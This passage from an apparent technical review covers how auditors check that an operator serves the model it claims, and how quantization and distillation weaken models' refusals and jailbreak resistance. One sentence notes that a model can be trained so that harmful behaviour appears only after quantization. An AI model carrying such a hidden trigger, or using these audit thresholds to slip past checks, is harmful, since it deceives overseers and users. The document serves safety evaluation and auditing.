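With these conditions fixed, repeated runs gave identical bits unless the software used atomic additions. In an atomic addition, several groups of threads add their partial results to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. That order depends on memory delays and even on the chip's temperature, so an emulator could not predict it from any practical record. Cankaya found atomic additions in a kernel that unpacks compressed weights. One compressed copy of Qwen3-8B gave results that varied between runs with that kernel but not with another. The only other model whose results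 varied was Kimi-K2-Thinking, again because of how its weights were unpacked.

This was the only true randomness Cankaya found, but there may be other kinds, since an Nvidia attention routine on the GH200 also varied between identical runs. Training is harder to reproduce than ordinary use because its kernels use atomic additions more often, although deterministic alternatives exist.

### The cost of checking

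An auditor doesn't have to reproduce everything. If a fraction *p* of an operator's records are wrong and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 0.1% of records are wrong, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The operator only needs to store a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes) of the last layer's activation at the last token, which the auditor can compare with their own result.

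Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic for 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would occupy about three large server CPUs for a day. Imitating the GPU's order of addition would take at least ten times as much CPU time, or roughly a quarter of an hour per text on one CPU. This looks optimistic. At the speed that Badash and colleagues measured, the matrix multiplications for a single text would take about five days. They used a smaller processor and had not optimized their program, but those differences would have to account for a gap of several hundredfold. An auditor who can get the same model of GPU should rerun the computation on it.

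Cryptographic proofs, which let an auditor check a computation without repeating it, are currently slower still. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes about 800 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take about 18 days.

### Testing whether a difference is harmless

Often the auditor has a different GPU, or the operator hasn't recorded the batch sizes. The auditor then can't compare results exactly, but can still detect large deviations. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, switching to another 4-bit format changed the results more than 20 times as much as changing the chip did. Changing the batch size had about the same effect as changing the chip, so it was undetectable.

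Karvonen and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. The operator and the auditor agree on a seed, so both add the same random numbers to the logits before picking the token with the highest total. The auditor runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model once, which is faster than generating it again, and computes a score for each token:

score = (total of the auditor's top token) − (total of the operator's token)

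If the auditor and the operator chose the same token, the score is zero. Suppose the auditor's totals are 21.30 for "Queens" and 21.26 for "New". If the operator's text has "New", the score is 0.04, which rounding could explain. If it has a token with a total of 18.30, the score is 3, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

With correct settings, more than 98% of tokens match. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens, limiting the influence of extreme values, and compares the average with those from trusted runs. Karvonen and colleagues used trusted runs on two types of GPU, with the model on one GPU or split across four.

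The test was scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a test that separates two groups perfectly and 0.5 for guessing, counting only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. It detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits. Minor changes leave more than 95% of tokens the same, so the test usually can't show that one particular answer came from the wrong set-up.

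Activations give a stronger signal because they differ even when the tokens match. In a second version of the test, the operator multiplies each activation by an agreed random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few, and sends the result with the text. The auditor does the same and measures the distance between the two results. This version detected 4-bit quantization from as few as two tokens. It doesn't require a shared seed, but it checks only the forward pass, not how the software picked the tokens.

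The tests also help honest operators find their own mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the server from choosing the most likely tokens, so that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English prompts. To imitate such faults, they made a sampler choose 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or top 32 instead of following the model's logits. The test detected both versions for Llama 3.1 8B, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with trusted runs from several set-ups, the basic test missed the milder top-2 version.

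The weak point is deciding which numerical differences count as harmless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used program for running models differed from another by about as much as 8-bit storage did. Karvonen and colleagues left the first program out of their main set of trusted runs because including it would have made the test too tolerant, but another auditor might reasonably accept it. Either way, the threshold is based on the size of numerical differences, and nobody has shown that a difference below it leaves refusals or other safety behaviour unchanged.

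### Which check to use, and what a match means

Exact reproduction suits an operator with a fixed, well-documented set-up and no atomic additions. It is the better choice when a single answer is in dispute or a developer wants to replay a particular failure. Statistical testing is more practical for routine checks across many kinds of hardware, and for customers who want to know whether a hosting company has compressed an open-weight model. Both methods need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use either on a closed model without the developer's help. With greedy decoding, the statistical test needs no shared seed and customers can run it today, but the result covers only greedy requests.

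An exact match shows that the recorded weights, input and settings produce the recorded numbers, which is very strong evidence that the operator ran that computation. It does not establish that the behaviour is safe, because if a model gives dangerous instructions, a perfect emulator will give the same ones.

A match can still support a safety claim by linking the tested copy to the deployed one. Suppose a laboratory measured a 98% refusal rate on a 16-bit model, and random checks confirm that the server runs those weights in that format. The measured rate then applies to the deployed model for similar prompts and settings. The checks don't cover input or output filters that run outside the model, so a claim that depends on such a filter needs separate evidence.

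## Does a quantized copy keep the original's safety behaviour?

An 8-bit copy usually refuses about as often as the original. A 4-bit copy may refuse more often, less often or about as often, and its scores on ordinary tasks don't show which. So far, the only reliable way to find out is to run the safety tests on the copy itself.

### How 4-bit rounding works

The software reduces each of a model's weights to one of sixteen values by splitting the weights into small groups, picking a step size for each group, and rounding each weight to a multiple of that step. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.03, and the sixteen codes are the whole numbers from −8 to 7. A step of 0.1 is just large enough for the top code, 7, to represent the largest weight, 0.70.

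| Original weight | Stored code | Rounded weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.3 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |

The file stores the codes and the step. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the step would have to be 1, and the other three weights would all become 0. Small groups limit this damage but take more space, because each group needs its own step. In practice, groups often have 32 or 64 weights.

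The effect of rounding on a layer's output depends on the input. If all four inputs are 1, the exact sum is 0.52 and the rounded weights give 0.50, because the errors partly cancel. If the inputs are 0, 1, −1 and −1, the exact sum is −0.48 and the rounded weights give −0.40, because the errors add up. Two sets of rounding errors of the same size can therefore affect a model differently.

The simplest method is to round each weight to the nearest value. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. Suppose two weights are both 0.14 and their inputs are usually equal. Simple rounding turns both into 0.1, so their total is 0.2 instead of 0.28. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.1, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.18 to 0.2, which gives a closer total of 0.3.

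AWQ reduces the rounding error in weights that multiply large activations. It scales these weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0, an error of 0.03. If AWQ first doubles the weight to 0.06, it rounds to 0.1. With the input halved, this acts like a weight of 0.05, so the error is only 0.02. Both GPTQ and AWQ run the model on a small sample of text, the calibration data, to measure which inputs are typical.

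GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. It supports rounding schemes with names like Q4_K_M, where the number is roughly the bits per weight. These schemes arrange the groups in larger blocks and store the step sizes in a few bits too. Q4_K_M also uses 6 bits per weight for some of the more sensitive weight matrices. The schemes can use calibration data but don't need it.

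None of these methods takes refusals into account. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard methods minimize the difference between the original's outputs and the copy's, and that this measure includes nothing specific to safety training.

### Refusals that fall while quality holds

Developers who quantize a model usually check that its answers are still good. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined whether this check can replace a safety test. The study covers six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, in 51 model-format pairs that include six baselines. The quality scores measured the answers' coherence and their similarity to reference answers.

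Kadadekar calls a pair a hidden danger if quality improves or falls by no more than 2 percentage points while refusals of harmful requests fall by at least 10 points. Nine pairs met this definition, with refusals falling by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 quantized copies made with AWQ or GPTQ.

| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal rate, as scored by a judge model (points) |
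|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

AWQ, GPTQ and Q4_K_M all store most weights in 4 bits, so the number of bits does not explain the difference between them.

The losses are more certain than their exact size. The 68-point figure comes from a separate measure that Kadadekar calls direct refusal, while the largest change based on the judge model's labels was 57 points. For one build, keyword matching and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart. But all nine cases remained when a second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers.

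The two largest losses, 68 and 62 points, were in copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The main quality score of both copies rose by about 8 points. That rise is suspicious because rounding removes information, and the score may reflect wording more than quality. But developers use scores like this to approve copies. Builds with higher quality scores refused more often in three of the six models and less often in the other three.

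### Shifts in opposite directions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three chat models (3 to 4 billion parameters each) with their 16-bit originals. One set of prompts tested whether a model continues an answer that has already begun to comply with a harmful request. Another tested whether it refuses disguised harmful requests.

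The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful answers in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B did not change on that test, but it complied with fewer disguised requests, 34.8% compared with 45.0%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

Llama's quantized copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same disguised style (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original), so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

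The size of Qwen's shift is uncertain. It was 6.2 points by a judge model's labels and 19.4 points by Kaya's own (95% confidence interval 6 to 33). Many answers stopped at the 128-token limit, and the judge often didn't count an answer as harmful if it broke off soon after starting to comply.

### Why an 8-bit copy changes answers but not the rate

Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which assigned ordinary text nearly the same probability as the originals did. But the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B wrote exactly the same text as the original for only 8% of prompts. The judge's label changed for 54 of 562 prompts (9.6%), but the share of harmful answers rose by only 0.7 percentage points. That means about 29 answers became harmful and 25 became harmless.

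Near-ties between tokens cause these changes, as they do when batch size changes. If an answer was already close to the boundary between refusing and complying, one changed token can push it to either side. Changes in either direction are about equally likely, so they nearly cancel. In the 4-bit copy, however, the 101 label changes did not cancel, because 68 answers became harmful and 33 became harmless.

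A tester therefore learns very little from a few differing answers. A useful test compares the two rates on the same prompts, and it needs many of them. If 18% of labels change, as in that 4-bit copy, a test with 562 prompts can measure the net shift to within about 3.5 points. Getting within 1 point would take about 7,000 prompts.

### The pattern of the error matters

Rounding changes the weights slightly, so any other change of the same size might have had the same effect. To test this, Kaya added artificial errors to the original weights. Let *W* be the original weights and *E* the rounding error, so the 4-bit weights are *W* + *E*. In the four-weight example, *E* is (0, 0.03, −0.02, −0.03).

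A shuffled error has the same numbers in a different order, such as (−0.03, 0, 0.03, −0.02). Reversing the sign of the error gives *W* − *E*, or (0.70, −0.36, 0.14, 0.06). Other builds used random noise of the same overall size as the real error, or the real error halved or doubled. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant answers, in percentage points, on the test where each model had shifted.

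| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The direction of the shift depends on the pattern of the error, and for a given pattern, a larger error has a larger effect. The shuffled and random errors moved both models in both directions, with averages of +0.4 for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. If only size mattered, they would have moved each model about as far as the real error did, and in the same direction. Reversing the real error reversed the sign of the estimate, and scaling it down or up made the shift smaller or larger.

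This conclusion is firmer for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled errors produced an average shift of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, so part of the effect may not depend on the exact arrangement of the errors. Neither reversed error had a significant effect by itself, although each differed clearly from the real copy. Six shuffled or random errors per model are too few to show how much the effects of such errors vary.

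A likelihood check isn't enough to show that a copy keeps the original's safety behaviour. The half-size error in Llama changed the average log-likelihood of the original's harmless answers by only 0.005 nats per token, but it lowered the model's compliance with disguised requests by 5.8 points. This copy would probably pass the usual check, which averages over harmless text.

The quantization method also mattered. AWQ shifted Qwen by +4.8 points, nearly the same as simple rounding did, but shifted Llama by only +1.0. Q4_K_M caused no significant shift in either model, although it changed the labels of 15.8% of Qwen's answers and 11.5% of Llama's.

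### What happens to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. One can estimate it by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. A natural and convenient way to check the copy's refusals would be to see whether its direction is the same as the original's.

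Kadadekar made this check with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. It stayed above 0.97 in every quantized copy tested, an angle of at most 14 degrees, so the check missed the change in copies that had lost much of their refusal behaviour. This is possibly because it compares only the directions, and doesn't measure how far a harmful prompt moves the activations along that direction or how later layers respond.

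Kaya measured how far the activations moved, but this did not reliably predict behaviour either. In the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, activations were not as far along the refusal direction as in the original, as expected of a copy that refuses less. But activations in several other builds shifted by nearly the same amount without those builds complying more often. In the 4-bit copy itself, they shifted even more on the disguised requests, where its behaviour stayed about the same.

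Kadadekar also looked at the neurons that react most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this did not distinguish the copies that stopped refusing from those that kept refusing.

The wording of refusals was more informative, since copies that refused less often also began their refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar combined four measures of this kind into a score that flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, and rated 23 of 45 builds as low risk. The score was fitted to these same builds, so it may do worse on others. It also requires running harmful prompts on the copy, which is already most of what a safety test involves.

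### Why audits disagree

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found that the safest 4-bit method for one model was the least safe for another. The table gives the share of safe answers to 1,067 prompts they selected for difficulty. QUIK leaves the most influential weights unrounded, and QuIP# rounds weights in small sets instead of one at a time.

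| Copy | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |

We would expect this if the result depends on the specific rounding error, which differs for each combination of model and method. Kaya suggests that audits can disagree even about the same model for this reason. A possible example is Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ, which lost 23 points in refusal rate in Kadadekar's study but barely changed in Kaya's. But the two studies used different prompts and may have built their copies differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the rounding.

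Some of the disagreement comes from broken copies. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, made Gemma-7B produce only invalid or irrelevant text. On two safety tests, the automatic graders scored every answer as a successful attack. The scores alone would have made the copy look extremely dangerous, but Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the problem and left the copy out of their later analysis.

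*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports a milder case, in which a simple 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B appeared to comply with 78% of unsafe requests, compared with 57% for the original. However, 42% of the copy's answers were highly repetitive, compared with 3% of the original's, so at least part of the increase probably reflects useless text. On multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rank the given answers, the same copy lost at most about 5 points.

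The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent. Agnihotri and colleagues use "jagged robustness" for the uneven way quantization affected its abilities and safeguards.

| Qwen3-4B | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | Simple 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Complies with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
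| Succeeds at everyday requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

Each figure comes from one run on 300 prompts. With so few prompts, a difference of about 6 points in the first row could easily be chance, so we can't conclude from the table that the simple 4-bit copy complies with more unsafe requests, or that the AWQ copy complies with fewer. The 11-point rise in deception is less likely to be chance.

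Sampling settings can also inflate an effect. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 0.3% of the time before quantization and 42.4% of the time after 4-bit AWQ. But the 0.3% was measured under normal use, and the 42.4% under sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals. Under those same settings, attacks on the original succeeded 25.1% of the time. When both models were tested under the same settings, the increase ranged from about 5 to 17 percentage points across six settings. Attacks on an 8-bit AWQ copy also succeeded more often than on the original, which is evidence against treating 8 bits as always safe.

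When a compression method also retrains the model, the training data can affect its safety. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, 18.5% of attacks succeeded against a 4-bit copy adjusted on ordinary conversations. Using ten harmful examples instead raised this to 77.4%. Even quantization-aware training, in which the weights adapt to the rounding, raised the rate from 0.3% to 16.9% when it used ordinary conversations. Google used training of this general kind for its compressed Gemma 4 models, but with a different procedure, so the result is a reason to test those models, not evidence that they are unsafe.

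Finally, most audits use only English, so they can miss most of the loss of safety that quantization causes. Al Hakim and colleagues measured how often models responded safely to harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. GPTQ left Qwen2.5-7B's English rate at 87%, but its Korean rate fell from 81% to 74% and its Arabic rate from 81% to 72%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the English rate fell by 5 points and the Arabic rate fell from 32% to 15%.

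### Knowledge that comes back

Quantization can partly undo unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, from a model. According to Wee and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models recovered up to 83% of the unlearned information after quantization.

The likely reason is that unlearning changes the weights only slightly, to avoid harming the model's other abilities. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.09 and the quantization step is 0.1, both values round to 0.1 and the change disappears. A claim that unlearning removed knowledge from a model must therefore be tested separately on the quantized copy.

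Rounding might erase safety training in the same way, and some researchers describe the loss of refusals as a return to the model's behaviour before safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.2-3B refused more often after quantization. Developers can also train a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

### Repairs

One way to repair a quantized copy is to keep the weights that matter most for safety at their original precision. Chen and colleagues find these weights by estimating how much each one affects the model's answers to calibration prompts. With the same sampling settings throughout, attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, 37.1% against the AWQ copy and 30.6% against the repaired copy.

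Al Hakim and colleagues use a similar method, but subtract each weight's importance for general ability from its importance for safety and fairness. They keep 60% of the weights at 16 bits, which gives an average of about 11 bits per weight. This saves only 30% of the original's space, while a full 4-bit copy saves 75%. Keeping 20% at 16 bits lowers the average to about 6 bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, that version still gave fewer harmful answers than the original on two tests, but lost almost 3 points on a multiple-choice safety test.

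Repaired copies don't always behave like the original. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B with 60% of the weights protected gave safe answers to 66% of harmful requests in Korean, compared with 15% for the original. Users may welcome the safer answers, but the original's test results don't describe the repaired copy either.

Another approach is to train the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own. Chen and colleagues did this while updating only the safety-critical weights. In a 4-bit copy made with QLoRA, a method that fine-tunes a compressed model, the attack success rate fell from about 42% to 2.4%. Selecting the weights mainly saved time, since ordinary preference training without this selection also reached 2.4% but took 3.8 hours of GPU time instead of 1.2.

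Wee and colleagues make the repair during quantization, for copies with both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. Their method adjusts how the layers are scaled and rotated before rounding, to bring the copy's outputs closer to those of the safety-trained model and move them further from those of the same model before that training. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6, a copy made with the best earlier method scored 57.5, and a copy made with theirs scored 60.1.

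This result is weak evidence about refusals, because SafetyBench tests whether a model knows which answer is safe, not whether it refuses to help. Kharinaev and colleagues gave SafetyBench to a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which the refusal direction had been removed. It scored 73.9, the same as the normal model, but it answered only 63% of difficult prompts safely, compared with 93% for the normal model.

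Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to restore refusals that a model loses when a developer fine-tunes it for a new task. They choose the 8-bit scaling so that activations on harmful prompts move away from those on harmless ones. In fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6%. This is good for safety, but it also shows that an 8-bit format can change refusals a great deal if someone chooses the scaling for that purpose.

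### Larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Kharinaev and colleagues list two earlier audits that include models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, but both used multiple-choice questions, which can fail to detect a loss of refusals. There seem to be few or no published refusal tests of quantized models above about 13 billion parameters.

The closest evidence on whether model size matters comes from a study of social bias. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized copies of ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger models were not consistently more stable. On one test, 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased even where the average showed no significant change. Answers that the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11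 times as likely to change as confident ones, which fits the rule that small margins are the easiest to overturn.

A steady average can also hide harm to particular groups. In the same study, bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. More refusals on one topic could similarly mask fewer on another, so testers should report refusal rates by topic as well as overall.

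Chang, Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?* They found that different 3-bit and 4-bit methods tend to make large errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82 between methods. The model therefore seems to largely determine which texts are affected most. This is compatible with Kaya's result, because two methods can both change the same answer a lot, but in opposite directions. However, the texts were ordinary web pages, so the finding does not show whether a large model would refuse more or less after quantization.

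## Can a distilled student stand in for its teacher?

A distilled student usually cannot stand in for its teacher. It can score about as well as the teacher and still give different answers, and it can refuse harmful requests less often than both the teacher and the model it started from. It can also pick up unwanted traits from training text that seems unrelated to those traits. Developers therefore have to test the student itself before deploying it, and the results are weak evidence about the teacher.

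### Two ways to distil

One method trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher continues a sentence about Feynman's birthplace with "Queens" 70% of the time, "New" 25% and "Brooklyn" 5%. Ordinary training text would contain only one of these words. In distillation, the student learns from all three probabilities, usually by minimizing the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and its own at each position. Developers often raise the temperature of both models first so that less likely tokens count for more. A temperature of 2 turns the teacher's 70, 25 and 5% into about 54, 32 and 14%.

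This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies with closed models often keep private. The other method needs only text. The teacher writes answers to a set of prompts, and training makes each token of those answers more likely under the student:

loss = −ln *Q*(teacher's answer, given the prompt)

Here *Q* is the student's probability for that answer.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) describes both methods and a hybrid, in which the student generates some of the texts and learns from the teacher's probabilities for them. The hybrid helps the student recover from its own mistakes.

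None of these methods forces the two models to agree on inputs outside the training set, because the loss is an average over the training prompts. If all the prompts are maths problems, a student that refuses every harmful request can have the same loss as one that complies with them all. How the student responds to harmful requests then depends on its starting weights and on side effects of the training.

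### Agreement and accuracy

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished fidelity, which is how closely the student matches the teacher's predictions, from performance, which is how well the student does the task. People had often confused the two. A simple measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of inputs for which both models give the same top answer.

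Agreement needs careful interpretation because accuracy alone produces some of it. Two models that are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore also compared each teacher with students of a different teacher, and found that these often agreed with it nearly as much as its own students did.

The student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images in an easy case, where a small network classified handwritten digits. When a larger network sorted photographs into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student and teacher had the same architecture. For a teacher made of five networks, the highest agreement was 86%. Some students were more accurate than a teacher with the same architecture, so they cannot have copied it exactly.

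The student could have matched its teacher perfectly, since the teacher's own weights were a solution, but training did not find that solution. One student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of random weights and at least 37.5% of the teacher's weights, agreement reached almost 100%. This may partly explain why a quantized copy, which starts as the original, usually stays much closer to it than a student does to its teacher.

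In one of these experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student averaged 0.84 nats on test images. By Pinsker's inequality, the frequency of any given label could then differ by up to 65 percentage points, so the bound is too loose to show that a safety result for the teacher also holds for the student.

Fidelity can still matter for performance. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only a fraction of the teacher's training data. The more distillation increased agreement with the teacher, the more it improved performance, although agreement never reached 100%. Distillation made image classifiers' internal features more like the teacher's than training on ordinary labels did, but it often made language models' features less like the teacher's. A student that predicts text well may therefore be a poor model of how its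 teacher works.

Ramesh and colleagues measured agreement for language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They distilled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 0.5-billion-parameter one and compared it with the same small model after ordinary training. Distillation raised agreement with the teacher from 74% to 85% on one set of simple arithmetic problems and from 71% to 82% on another. On GSM8K, a set of harder school maths problems, agreement after distillation was only 35%. The student got 28 to 36% of those problems right, depending on the method, so most of the agreement could come from problems that both models solved.

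The two models' written solutions also differed. Ramesh and colleagues scored how much the wording overlapped and found that distillation raised the score on GSM8K only from 47 to 51 out of 100. They give an example in which teacher and student reach the right answer by entirely different steps.

In maths, both models tend towards the same output because there is a correct answer. Borderline harmful requests lack this constraint, and one model may refuse where another helps, so we should expect less agreement on refusals unless the training data covers them.

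### Students of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known distilled students are probably the six that DeepSeek released with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the students have between 1.5 and 70 billion. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that R1 and its distilled students differ in safety training. DeepSeek gave R1 a late stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The students had no reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek documents no comparable safety training for them.

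The order of the stages may have made this worse. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples before the stage that rewarded safety. The students were also trained on about 800,000 samples, which suggests they were the same ones. If so, the students' training text predates the teacher's safety stage.

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested R1, its 70-billion-parameter student, and the Llama model that the student started from. The table shows the share of harmful tasks on which each model behaved safely.

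| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) | 70B student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests. It was less safe than its teacher, R1, on two of them, but three times as likely as R1 to behave safely when asked to help with cyberattacks. On the first test, the student's safety score was more than 20 points lower than its starting model's in some categories, such as security risks, but 11 points higher for hateful and toxic content.

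*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six students with related models that had not learned from R1. On multiple-choice questions about risky content in Chinese, four students scored 3.5 to 9.8 points lower than their counterparts, and the other two scored 2.9 and 7.3 points higher.

Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom conclude that distillation mostly reduced safety, but the results of their other test are less clear. When the models wrote their own responses to risky questions, the share of harmful responses fell for four students and rose by about one point for the other two. Some of the comparisons may also use the wrong baseline. Zhang's team used versions trained to follow instructions as baselines, while Yamaguchi and colleagues list the starting points of two students as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B,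 apparently without that training. The 70B comparison doesn't have this problem.

The students seem to have inherited something about refusal from R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied prompts that a student sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, and found that the first sentence of its reasoning often determined the outcome. Given a request about identity theft, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student complied nearly every time if its reasoning began with trying to figure out how someone might do this, and refused every time if it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. The same opening sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen student of R1. This suggests a shared source, but the experiment did not include R1 itself.

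### Students that learn from harmless data or refusals

The R1 students learned long reasoning as well as new answers, so it is hard to isolate the cause of their losses. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler experiment in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small models that already had safety training and distilled larger models from the same families into them, using only harmless instructions. One version of the training text used the chat format, in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's, and another was plain text. All the tests used the chat format.

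The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests. The last column is for students that learned from the dataset's reference answers, with no teacher.

| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
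| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation in the chat format weakened refusals in every row, sometimes severely. But for Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, training without a teacher weakened them about as much. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training on harmless text, with or without distillation.

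Budathoki and colleagues blame the rise in compliance mainly on the format of the student's training text, but their results don't fully support this. When the student used the chat format and the teacher saw plain text, Gemma complied with 18.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests, close to its original 16.0%. Compliance rose to 51.4% only when both models used the chat format.

Training a student on its teacher's refusals can also make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three students on its responses. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher 3.1% of the time. For Gemma-2-2B, the success rate rose from 5.0% before distillation to 21.6% after.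 For Qwen3-8B it rose from 5.7% to 8.3%, and for Llama-3-8B from 12.5% to 13.9%, although the last increase was not statistically significant.

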